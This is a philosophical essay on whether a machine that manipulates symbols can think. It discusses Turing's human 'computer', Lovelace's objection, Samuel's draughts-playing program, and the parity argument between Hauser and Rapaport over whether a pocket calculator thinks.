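# Whether a machine that manipulates symbols can think: the argument from people who follow procedures

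## Symbols, procedures and what it means to carry one out

Whether a machine can think is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and since the middle of the twentieth century people have mostly asked it about the digital computer. A digital computer manipulates symbols by changing marks or signals into other marks or signals under fixed rules. People do this too when they add a column of figures or file papers in alphabetical order. Sceptics hold that a machine carrying out rules thinks only what its makers told it to think, and so does no thinking of its own. The usual reply is that a person who carries out the same rules is doing the same thing, so any verdict on the machine also applies to the person. Both sides rely on the notions of symbol, rule and procedure, which people use loosely in everyday speech.

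### Symbols and their form

A symbol is a mark or signal of a recognisable type that people use to stand for something. The figure 7, a knot in a tally cord and a high voltage on a wire are all symbols. A symbol's form is whatever lets a reader tell it from other symbols, which on paper is its shape. Its meaning is what it stands for, which for a 7 might be seven chairs or the seventh day of the month.

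A symbol's form and its meaning can vary independently. The shape X is a letter in English and the number ten in Roman numerals, while 7 and VII are different shapes for one number. Ari Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, applies this point to computing. He argues that any physical object that represents one set of symbols could represent countless others, and that only an encoding scheme ties the object to the symbols. A programmer who wants a computer to alphabetise the books on a shelf writes 1 for A, 26 for Z and so on. The computer then compares numbers, which stand for letters only by the programmer's convention. Schulman concludes that a computer, taken purely as a physical object, does no arithmetic, just as a dropped ball does no physics. One can distinguish form from meaning without accepting that conclusion, and for now it is enough that a rule can be about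 form alone.

Symbol manipulation is the changing of marks or signals into others by rules that depend only on their form, not on what they stand for. "Where 6 stands above 9, write 5" is a rule of this kind. "Underline every prime number" becomes one only when someone spells out how to find the primes using just the shapes of the numerals.

### Procedures

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of exact steps that someone can carry out without insight or ingenuity. Logicians speak of an "effective method", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

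1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of them written in a finite number of symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that human being.

The words "in principle" matter because a method can be effective even if nobody could finish it in practice. The encyclopedia's example is the truth-table test, which shows whether a formula of elementary logic is true regardless of whether its parts are true or false. A formula with ten parts needs 1,024 rows, and one with thirty needs more than a billion, so no clerk would ever finish. The fourth condition is the vague one, since it leaves "insight" unexplained. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*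 quotes a definition by the philosopher Jack Copeland that makes the condition a little more concrete by describing the person following the list as an "obedient human clerk".

The steps of a procedure must be small enough for the worker who carries it out. In one of Schulman's methods for sorting a shelf of books, the worker finds the alphabetically first book, swaps it into first place, and repeats this with the remaining books. A librarian can treat "find the first book" as a single step, but a less able helper needs it broken down: write down a title, compare it with the next one, keep whichever comes earlier, and continue to the end of the shelf. Schulman calls a step primitive when the worker can do it without being told how. A computer's primitives are very small, such as comparing or adding two numbers.

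### Adding 36 and 59 by shape

Most people learn column addition in terms of numbers: six and nine make fifteen, so they write down the five and carry the one. But we can rewrite the method without mentioning numbers.

The clerk has squared paper, with one numeral written above another of the same length. He also has a look-up table, with the ten digit shapes down the side and again along the top, and so a hundred entries. Each entry is a digit shape, sometimes with a stroke beside it. Where 6 meets 9 the entry is "5, stroke"; where 3 meets 5 it is plain "8". Finally he has a paper strip on which the shapes 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 stand in a row. These are his rules:

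1. Start at the right-hand column.
2. Find the column's upper shape down the side of the table and its lower shape along the top. Copy the entry where they meet onto scrap paper.
3. If there is a stroke above the column, exchange the copied digit for the next one on the strip. If the copied digit is 9, exchange it for 0 and add a stroke beside it.
4. Write the digit from the scrap under the column. If the scrap also has a stroke, put a stroke above the next space to the left.
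5. If that space has digits in it, go to it and return to rule 2. If it has none, write 1 below any stroke there, and stop.

For 36 and 59, the right-hand column has 6 over 9. The table entry is "5, stroke", and nothing stands above the column, so the clerk writes 5 and puts a stroke above the column to the left. That column has 3 over 5, for which the entry is 8. Because of the stroke, he writes the next shape on the strip, 9, instead. The next space to the left is empty and has no stroke, so he stops, with 95 written under the line.

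The clerk never needed to know that 36 is a number. If someone replaced the ten digits with ten squiggles he had never seen, in the numerals, the table, the strip and the rules, he could work just as before, though he could no longer guess that he was doing addition. Schulman describes a similar worker, who follows a long list of instructions of the kind "decide if these two numbers are equal" and completes the task perfectly without any idea what it was. The meaning comes from whoever set the sum and whoever reads the answer.

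A child who has memorized the table can also do the sum. The child very likely knows what 36 means, but none of the five rules requires that knowledge, so the child can follow them without using it. An engineer could also build a pocket calculator to follow the rules, with a distinct pattern of signals for each shape, a memory for the hundred entries and a circuit to carry out the steps in order.

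Real pocket calculators do not add in this way. They work in binary, with signals that take only two values, which people write as 0 and 1. In plain binary 36 is 100100, 59 is 111011 and their sum is 1011111. The addition table for binary has four entries in place of a hundred. The sum has six columns in place of two, and its only carry comes out of the leftmost column, whereas in the clerk's sum it came out of the rightmost. (Many calculators use a compromise, with a separate group of four binary signals for each decimal digit, and this needs a different set of steps again.)

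So the clerk and the calculator reach 95 by different steps, and the phrase "the same procedure" is ambiguous. Schulman's bookshelf shows the same ambiguity. A worker could sort it by picking a book at random, moving the alphabetically earlier books to its left and the later ones to its right, and then sorting each part the same way. The owner would find the same sorted shelf, though the operations were quite unlike those described earlier. "The same procedure" can mean strictly the same steps, or more loosely the same answers to the same questions. In the looser sense, a person who finds 95 in a printed book of sums has followed the clerk's procedure. That sense is too loose for any argument about thinking, which must concern what the clerk does to reach the answer.

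The mismatch is easy to fix in this case. A person can learn to add in binary, and a programmer can make a computer follow the five rules above one at a time. Even then, the two processes match only in the steps listed. The rules don't specify how to find an entry in the table, which the clerk does with his eyes and brain and the machine does with transistors.

### The clerk in Turing's papers

The possibility of matching a person with a machine step by step would be only a curiosity if it held for addition alone. The reason to think it extends to other procedures comes from an analysis of people. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1936) wanted to know which numbers one can calculate digit by digit, so he needed an exact account of calculating by rote. The "computer" in his paper is a man with a pencil. In 1936 the word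 still named an occupation that employed many thousands of people.

Turing simplified the man's situation. The man writes on squared paper, "like a child's arithmetic book", but a long strip of squares would do, since the second dimension is only a convenience. He uses a finite number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that he would confuse them. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. To find out whether two long rows of nines have the same length, for example, he has to tick them off figure by figure. Turing also assumed, for the same reason he gave for symbols, that only a finite number of "states of mind" matter to the work. He added that the man can avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more on the paper.

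He then split the work into operations too simple to divide further. In one operation the man changes a symbol on a square he is looking at, or shifts his attention to a square within a fixed distance, and his state of mind may change as well. The symbols he sees and his current state of mind together determine what he does next and which state of mind follows. Column addition fits this pattern. A clerk can mark the carry with a stroke above the column or keep it in his head, and the sum is the same either way. A practised clerk would keep it in his head, and would then be in one of two states, carrying or not carrying.

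Turing then wrote, "We may now construct a machine to do the work of this computer", meaning the man doing the calculation. The machine has an internal configuration for each of the man's states of mind. A table lists, for each configuration and scanned symbol, the symbol to print or erase, the direction to move and the configuration to adopt next. Turing's first example has four configurations and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Logicians now call such devices Turing machines.

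Turing also offered a version without the "state of mind", which should suit readers who doubt that a state of mind can have a counterpart in a mechanism. A man can stop his calculation at any point and forget all about it, provided he leaves himself a note on how to continue. Suppose he does one step at each sitting and then writes the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and together with the symbols on the strip it determines exactly how far the calculation has got. Nothing the man remembers or understands from one sitting to the next can therefore affect the result, so long as he reads each note and does what it prescribes.

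The logician Emil Post independently arrived at much the same picture in the same year. In his paper, reproduced in *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989), a "worker" moves along a row of boxes and can do five things: mark a box, erase a mark, step right, step left, and check whether the current box is marked. Post expressly set aside how the marks symbolise a meaningful problem. An outside agency supplies the problem and takes away the answer, both in symbols, and the worker has no part in either step.

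Turing claimed that his machines can carry out every effective method, though he admitted that any argument for this must ultimately appeal to intuition. Few logicians have doubted the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's proposal after rejecting an earlier one by Alonzo Church as unsatisfactory. *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) recounts Gödel's objection that Turing was wrong to treat the mind as having a fixed, finite number of states, because a mind develops as it works and comes to understand its abstract terms more precisely. Gödel's two opinions are compatible because Turing's analysis covers a person calculating by rote and leaves open how much of human thinking is like that.

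By 1950 electronic computers existed, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explained them to philosophers by comparing them to the same clerk. This human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". His employer supplies the rules in a book and alters the book for each new job. He has as much paper as he wants. A digital computer has three parts. The store corresponds to the clerk's paper, rule book and memory. The executive unit performs single operations, such as one multiplication. The control takes the instructions in their proper order. In the machine, an instruction is itself a row of digits. For example, 6809430217 could mean "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in 4302", where the final 17 is the code for that kind of addition.

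Turing called the book of rules a "convenient fiction", because real human computers remember what they have to do. To program a machine for a complex task, one therefore asks a person how he does it and translates his answer into a table of instructions. Turing also briefly mentioned that the clerk follows the rules because he has no authority to deviate from them, whereas engineers build the machine's control so that it cannot deviate.

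People who follow procedures can be compared with Turing machines because Turing modelled the machines on people calculating. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked, "These machines are humans who calculate". A person with paper and pencil can also work through a Turing machine's table line by line, without any ingenuity. So for any procedure, one can describe a person and a machine that take the same steps.

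### The objection and the reply

Ada Lovelace stated the classic objection in her memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century and never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quoted the passage to dispute it. Later writers use Lovelace's objection to mean that a machine originates nothing because it does only what people know how to order it to do, so any thinking in its results belongs to the people who gave the orders.

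The parity argument starts from the clerk, who does only what his rule book prescribes. A machine can take the same steps in the same order, and if a person and a machine carry out the same procedure, then either both are thinking in doing so or neither is. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, applied a version of this argument to a calculator he named Cal. He argued that Cal calculates and calculating is thinking, so it seems that Cal thinks, and that some of the standards that would exclude Cal would also exclude human beings when they do the same kind of work. William Rapaport argued against this at a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991. His comments, titled "Because Mere Calculating Isn't Thinking", appear beside the essay in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*

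## The claim that a machine thinks only what it was told to think

### What Lovelace and Hartree wrote

In 1842 L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an account of Babbage's Analytical Engine in French. Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added notes, lettered A to G. The objection that bears her name comes from Note G of her *Notes by the Translator* (1843). She first warns readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She then denies that the engine originates anything, but grants that it can carry out any task people know how to set it. She adds that the engine can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and that its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

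When Turing quoted Lovelace's phrase "no pretensions whatever", he left out "whatever", which changes little. Adding "only" to her claim matters more. People usually repeat the claim as "a machine can do only what we tell it to do", and Turing put it that way later in his paper, with a footnote pointing out that Lovelace's sentence does not contain "only". Her sentence describes what the engine can do if someone gives it orders. The sentences on either side of it limit the engine's ability to discover mathematical truths.

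Lovelace also knew that orders of this kind do not specify the answers. In Note A she compares the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which extended mathematical tables by repeated addition. Before the Difference Engine could start, someone had to calculate the first values by hand. The Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of operations and some starting numbers. Lovelace granted that a person must still work out the operations, but compared this work to capital that brings in a much larger return. In one of her examples, the elimination of nine unknowns from ten equations, three punched cards used repeatedly could do the work of 330.

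Lovelace denied that the engine could originate anything, but she also expected it to produce results that would be new to its users. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion, and only 101 of them agreed exactly. She expected the engine to put an end to such errors of calculation. She wrote that one could even invent a mathematical law arbitrarily and obtain results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than an amusement.

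A blunter version of the claim is that a machine's designer and operator do all the thinking beforehand. People sometimes attribute this version to Douglas Hartree, an English mathematical physicist who lectured on the new calculating machines in 1948 and published the lectures in 1949. But Hartree did not extend it to all future machines. In a passage that Turing reproduces, Hartree quotes Lovelace and adds that her words do not rule out electronic equipment that will "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the possibility "a stimulating and exciting question", but said that the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any digital machine that did think for itself.

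### The argument and four senses of "told"

Lovelace and Hartree both stopped short of arguing that no machine can think. An argument for that conclusion would have to run roughly as follows:

1. Everything the machine does follows from its instructions.
2. Whoever gave the instructions did the thinking that the results require.
3. So the machine does none of that thinking.

The conclusion does not follow unless we also assume that once the author of the instructions has done the thinking, nobody has to do it again. This is plausible if the instructions contain the answer, but much less so if they contain only a way of finding it. For example, a teacher who devises a method of long division does some thinking, and a pupil who uses the method may do some more. The argument therefore depends on what "told" means, and the word has at least four senses.

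| Sense of "told" | What the author of the instructions does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the result | Puts the answer itself into the machine | A machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet |
| Specifying the steps | Lays down what to do at each point | The five rules for column addition |
| Determining the behaviour | Sets up a machine whose starting state and input fix everything it does | A program that turns one long number into another |
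| Foreseeing the behaviour | Knows beforehand what the machine will do | An engineer who tests a calculator on 36 + 59, expecting 95 |

Someone can specify every step a machine takes without having thought of the results or being able to predict them. Whoever drew up the clerk's addition table specified the steps for every sum, but may never have thought about adding 36 and 59. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. The program determined every reply, yet he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. Predicting what a machine will do is also different from telling it what to do, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without causing it.

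The first premise needs only the sense of determining. What a machine does follows from its program together with whatever people feed into it. (Even this can fail, because a machine may contain a random element, as Turing recommended for machines that learn. But nobody would say that a machine thinks merely because it contains the equivalent of dice.)

The second premise needs much more. An author who specified the result, or worked it out in advance, has done the thinking. An author who specified only the steps has thought of a method, and one who merely determined the behaviour may not have thought about the particular result at all. For example, Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and J. Koch published a proof in 1977 that used a computer to show that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, parts of the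 proof are too complex for mathematicians to verify without a computer's help. The three men devised the method, but they had not worked through those parts in their heads beforehand.

The argument is persuasive, then, only to a reader who takes "told" in a weak sense in the first premise and a strong sense in the second. Turing attributed this mistake to a common assumption among philosophers and mathematicians that when a mind is presented with a fact, it grasps all the consequences at once. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences" and will credit the person who supplied the facts with everything that follows from them.

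A defender of the argument can adopt a more modest second premise, that the author thought of the steps and that carrying them out takes no thinking. This avoids the slip, but the argument now depends entirely on a claim about carrying out steps, which people also do.

### A program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM provided an early test by writing a program that improved at draughts (checkers) with practice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* had dealt with control and communication in living things and machines, explained how game-playing programs of this kind work. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used IBM's draughts-playing machines as evidence that machines can outdo their designers.

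The simplest program scores every legal move by multiplying factors such as mobility and pieces gained or lost by fixed weights, then adding the results. It makes the move with the highest score. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and calculates which weights would have corresponded best to the games won, as against those lost or drawn. It then resumes play with the new weights.

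A much simplified example shows how adjusting weights can change a program's choice of move. Suppose a program counts only pieces, at 10 points each, and mobility, at 1 point for each extra move available. One move wins a piece but reduces mobility by 4, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. Another wins nothing but increases mobility by 3, so it scores 3. The program takes the piece. If the record of past games then leads it to raise the weight of mobility to 2, the scores become 10 − 8 = 2 and 6, and the program leaves the piece alone in the same position. The programmer supplied the two factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, but the program arrived at the new weight by applying that rule to past games, and the programmer might have taken the piece in that position.

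Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, draughts programs showed "a marked superiority" to the people who had programmed them, though they remained clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Samuel had told his program what to do in two of the four senses, because he specified the steps for choosing moves and adjusting weights, and these steps, together with the games played, determined every move. But he did not specify the moves themselves, and he could not have foreseen each one in time during a game, because anyone who could do that could have played as well as the program.

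Wiener rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He wrote that draughts programs "unquestionably" show originality, in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy. He conceded that people can probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand too late, after the machine had finished its task and done the damage.

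Samuel replied in *Science* that September, rejecting Wiener's conclusion. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out "which has not been put in". He says any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He did not change his mind in later writings. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) agreed with Wiener's earlier opinion that the dangers of machines do not come from any independent will, and judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

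Samuel was surely right that the aim of winning came from him. But his claim about subsidiary intentions is weaker than it looks. The program got from that aim to a move by scoring many positions and revising its weights, so the move follows from the aim roughly as a theorem follows from axioms. Nobody credits Euclid with every theorem that later geometers proved from his axioms. Samuel's point establishes whose purposes the program served, but not whether the program did any thinking in serving them. An employee who carries out an employer's plan also serves someone else's purposes, and may have to think hard about how to do it.

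Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. He thought it obviously true that a computer can do only what people program it to do, but held that this supports none of the conclusions people usually draw from it. A person can think, learn and create because of a biological endowment and the changes that experience makes to it. If a computer ever does these things, it will be because its program gives it the ability. The fact that a machine runs a program therefore counts neither for nor against its thinking. To judge whether it thinks, one has to look at what the particular program does.

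### Surprise, teaching and originality

Turing had answered several versions of Lovelace's objection ten years before this exchange. To the version that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of following well-known principles. A standard of originality strict enough to exclude every machine might exclude most human work too, so the question makes the objection harder to sustain, though it does not show that machines originate anything.

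Turing preferred the version of this objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. Machines surprised him constantly, he wrote, largely because he calculated what they would do in a hurried and slipshod way. He expected a critic to reply that such surprises come from a creative act by the person surprised and reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is true, but it also makes surprise a poor test of thinking, since a book can surprise its reader and nobody infers that the book thinks.

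Turing's third answer has held up better. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher would use reward signals to make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals to make it less likely. Since the machine would learn very slowly from these signals alone, the teacher would also give it orders and information in a symbolic language. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that these learning machines are the key to Turing's reply to Lovelace. Turing did return to her objection in the same part of his paper. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange to say that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

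A machine that learns can seem paradoxical, because its rules of operation are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so can never change. Turing replied that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In Samuel's program, the weights changed but the rule for adjusting them did not. The programmer therefore specifies the steps at one level, and the machine's history determines the steps at another. This weakens the claim that the programmer did the thinking, but it doesn't show that the machine did any.

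Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that his own attempt to teach a child machine was too unorthodox to count as a real success. He also compared a machine to an atomic pile. An idea put into a machine might die away, as a neutron's effect does in a pile below the critical size, or it might set off further ideas without end. He thought most human minds were below the critical size, and he left open whether anyone could build a machine above it. He called this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief".

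Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects that Turing changed the subject when he turned Lovelace's remark about originating into one about surprise. Her example in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) is a game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated. The move was one of many that the rules allowed, but it mattered because it upset strategic assumptions that the experts shared and made them reconsider their understanding of the game. People without those assumptions were surprised, if at all, that a machine could surprise experts. How surprising a move is therefore depends on what the onlookers believe, whereas originality, in Delacroix's view, depends on what the player can do.

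She argues that to originate something, a person must interpret a society's shared expectations and challenge them while remaining intelligible to its members. This takes "creative autonomy", the ability to question and change given rules or conventions. She contrasts it with "operational autonomy", which a pupil has after mastering long division and a computer has when it can play chess or Go. She judged that the machines of 2021 arguably lacked the ability to interpret that creative autonomy requires.

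Delacroix's distinction shows that surprise is not evidence of originality, but it has less bearing on whether machines can think. Her judgement concerns the machines of a particular year, and later machines might meet her standard. More importantly, a pupil who has mastered long division has only operational autonomy in doing it, yet most people would say that the pupil thinks while dividing. If they are right, a machine can think without being original.

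### Whether people are told as well

Philosophers discuss a similar objection to Lovelace's that concerns autonomy. In Rapaport's reconstruction, thinking requires autonomy, and calculators lack it because they "can only do what we tell them", so their calculating is not thinking. Hauser, whose calculator Cal was the target, answered with a dilemma about evidence. If we know about autonomy by introspection, from our own sense of acting freely, then nobody can know that anyone else has it, and therefore that anyone else thinks. If introspection is no evidence, then we cannot even be sure that we have autonomy ourselves.

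Hauser added that the objector would have to show both that some human acts are free in the strong sense that nothing settled them beforehand, and that no act of a computer is or could be free in that sense. Hauser was much more confident that he and his readers have beliefs and desires than he was of any such theory of free will, so he saw no reason to make the claim that they have them depend on the theory.

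Rapaport agreed with this and asked what "only do what we tell them" means. If it means that a machine's physical make-up and built-in procedures limit what it can do, he wrote, the same is true of people, so "either we both can think, or neither of us can!" If it means that a machine's behaviour is entirely predictable, he thought it false. On many pocket calculators, for example, one can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing the equals key repeatedly. The manual often does not mention this, and nobody need have intended it, since it is a by-product of how the machine works.

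Samuel anticipated the first of these replies. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's", and he expected readers to find the second belief as unacceptable as the first. Rapaport treats the second belief as a reason to reach the same verdict about whether people and machines think. His argument has force even if the question of free will is left open. If being determined by one's make-up and history rules out thinking, then people can think only if their make-up and history do not determine what they do, and very few people would accept that condition.

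The most promising way to resist the reply is to look for a difference in how people and machines respond to instructions. A clerk told to add a column can ask what the sum is for, point out a mistake in the rule book, suggest a quicker method or refuse to falsify the total. Other people can observe these responses, so Hauser's dilemma about introspection does not apply. Wiener linked such responses to intelligence when he compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A pocket calculator cannot question anything, in whatever sense it is "told" what to do.

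A machine might be able to disregard an order. In one design for Turing's child machine, when the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said this. It starts the homework only because it also holds, as a well-established fact, that everything the teacher says is true. Turing wanted to explain how an order could take effect, but his design also shows how one could fail. If experience led the machine to drop its belief in the teacher, it would not start the homework. Present-day language models do decline some of their users' requests, although it is harder to say in what sense anyone has told them to.

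An objector may say that a machine of this kind refuses only because its program makes it refuse. The program does determine the refusal, but temperament, upbringing and the state of his brain also determine whether a person refuses an order. The program should be compared with a clerk's nerve cells, not with his employer's orders. A clerk can refuse the orders but cannot choose how his nerve cells work, and a machine might likewise refuse its user's orders while remaining bound by its program.

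People and machines still differ in how far they can revise what others have taught them. Samuel's program could change the weights of its factors, but the list of factors stayed fixed. A person who learns draughts can think of a new factor, question the textbook's advice or decide that the game is a waste of time. Wiener arranged some of these abilities in levels, starting with playing by a fixed policy, then revising the policy in the light of past games, then judging how much of the past is still relevant. By 1960 engineers had built successful machines at the first level and were beginning to build them at the second. Wiener saw no definite limit to the levels that machines could reach, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. On this view the power to question instructions is a matter of degree, and it separates people only from simple machines.

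The point still holds against a simple machine, though. A clerk who adds a column exactly as ordered could refuse, even though he doesn't. If being able to refuse affects whether he is thinking, then he would be thinking while a calculator going through the same steps would not.

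## The parity argument: the same procedure, the same verdict

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Most people would accept each of these claims if they met it on its own:

1. A person doing long division is thinking.
2. A calculator doing long division does the same thing as the person.
3. If two things do the same thing, either both are thinking in doing it or neither is.
4. The calculator is not thinking.

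The four claims cannot all be true. If the person is thinking and the calculator does the same thing, then by claim 3 the calculator is thinking too, which claim 4 denies. Any three of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction.

"Thinking" here has to mean the thinking involved in doing the division. A clerk who plans his dinner while he divides is thinking, but nobody expects the calculator to do that too.

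"The same thing" also needs care, because a person and a machine can reach the same answer by different steps. To divide 952 by 28, most people start by guessing how many times 28 goes into 95. They try 3, find that 3 × 28 is 84, and bring down the 2 beside the remainder of 11 to make 112. Since 4 × 28 is 112, the answer is 34. A machine can find the 3 by subtracting 28 from 95 until less than 28 is left, which takes three subtractions (67, 39, 11). As with addition, a person can adopt the machine's steps, and claim 2 is worth discussing only when the person's listed steps match the machine's.

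People have rejected each of the four claims. Those who reject claim 4 reach the affirmative conclusion that the calculator is thinking. Those who reject claim 1 reach the negative conclusion that neither the person nor the calculator is thinking while dividing. Those who reject claim 2 hold what we can call the as-if view, that the calculator only behaves as if it were dividing, perhaps because it does not really follow rules or because its symbols mean nothing to it. Those who reject claim 3 agree that the steps are the same but say that thinking also requires something else, such as consciousness or a wider range of abilities.

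### Hauser's argument about Cal

Hauser gives up claim 4. In 1991 he argued that calculating is thinking and that his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. He considered both premises obvious. He called calculation a paradigm case of thinking, and everyone says that calculators add and divide.

Hauser compared the intuition that a calculator is too simple to think with Descartes's view of animals. Descartes saw no reason to grant minds to some animals and not to others, and he found oysters and sponges "too imperfect" to have them. Hauser thought it ironic that the older arguments denied minds to animals because animals cannot do things like mathematics, while many modern arguments deny minds to computers, which can do mathematics, because computers lack the emotions and senses that people share with animals.

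Hauser defends his argument with the rule that anyone who proposes a test of thinking that Cal fails must apply it to people too. Applying it only to machines would assume the point in dispute. He rejects any test that people would fail, or that nobody could know they pass, when we are confident that they are thinking. He used this rule against the objection that calculators lack autonomy, and again on consciousness. The rule still allows a test that people visibly pass and calculators visibly fail, such as noticing that an answer is absurd. Someone who proposes that test must explain why noticing absurd answers matters to whether a thing is calculating.

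Hauser relies on parity to defend the second premise, though neither premise mentions it. An argument of this form fails if a word changes meaning between the premises, and his critics say that "calculates" means one thing when said of people and another when said of Cal. He answered that if Cal follows the same addition procedure as he does, then Cal adds if he does, in exactly the same sense of the word. He also said that Cal's procedure need not be one that people normally use. It is enough that he could work through Cal's processing by hand and would be calculating if he did.

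This deals with the difference between binary circuits and decimal columns. It is most convincing if the person working by hand knows what the marks stand for. A clerk who worked through Cal's ones and zeros without knowing they had to do with numbers might not be calculating at all. We would need an account of what gives symbols their meaning to settle that.

The philosopher John Searle has compared computer models of the mind to computer simulations of storms, which don't make anyone wet. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, reply that most people are comfortable saying that a computer simulation of addition is addition. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, similarly argues that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. These examples support Hauser's second premise but don't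 directly support the first, since someone can agree that Cal adds and still deny that adding is thinking.

### Consciousness and other minds

According to the objection from consciousness, thinking is essentially subjective. There must be something it is like to be the thinker, and there is presumably nothing it is like to be Cal. Hauser replied that nobody can establish how far consciousness extends beyond himself. If we used consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people do. We don't seriously doubt this, and he thought we shouldn't, so consciousness cannot be our criterion.

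Turing had given much the same reply in 1950. He wrote that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Two people would then each believe that they think and the other does not. To avoid arguing about it forever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

However, Turing was defending a much more impressive machine than Cal. The machine in his example can discuss a sonnet it has written. When someone suggests replacing "a summer's day" with "a spring day", it answers that the line would no longer scan. Turing expected a critic who met such a machine to extend the polite convention to it. The same critic could reasonably refuse it to a calculator, which cannot discuss its sums.

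The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad held that mental states are private experiences, and concluded that nothing he could observe in other people counts as evidence that they have minds. In his reply, *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) agreed that the conclusion follows from the theory, but thought it better to reject the theory than to give up all claim to know that other people think.

A critic of Cal does not have to choose between these two positions, because what thinking requires is a separate question from how we find out who meets the requirement. We may judge other people to be conscious on indirect evidence, because they have brains like ours, grew up as we did and wince at the same injuries. The same kind of evidence gives us little reason to think a calculator is conscious, since it has little in common with us beyond the sums it can do. The critic can therefore apply a single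 standard to people and machines, as Hauser's rule requires, and still conclude that Cal fails it.

But the critic also needs a reason to think that calculating requires consciousness. Rapaport stated the objection as an argument that thinking requires subjectivity, calculating does not, and so calculating isn't thinking. He agreed with Hauser in rejecting the first premise. He also saw no evidence for the second, though he suspected that it was true. In his example, someone adds two numbers in his head while a calculator adds them too. Two processes are going on, and at least the one in his head involves experience. In a second case, the person never learned to add and knows only which buttons to press. He is adding, in that he gets the sum by pressing them, yet he can truthfully say that he does not know how to add. Rapaport wondered whether it would be better to say only that an adding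 process is going on.

### Whether a thinker needs many abilities

Philosophers since Plato have held that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts. If that is right, a thing made of parts that each do one simple job cannot be a mind. Rapaport found this too vague and outdated to use. He added that if thinking is computation, it does have parts, because any computation consists of basic operations that a program orders, chooses between and repeats.

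Hauser considered a more plausible version, which holds that thinking requires enough connected mental abilities of various sorts. On this view, if Cal can only calculate, it is not thinking and perhaps not even calculating. Hauser granted that this might exclude Cal without excluding any person, but he doubted that it would exclude a programmable computer, which can do many things.

He then imagined programming his laptop, which he called Sparky, to imitate Cal, working out the same sums by the same steps. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not, merely because Sparky has other abilities or could acquire them. Hauser quoted the philosopher Fred Dretske's observation that we do not deny that someone can love just because he cannot do differential calculus. Hauser concluded that anyone who presses the objection must explain how many other abilities a thing needs in order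 to calculate, which ones, and why.

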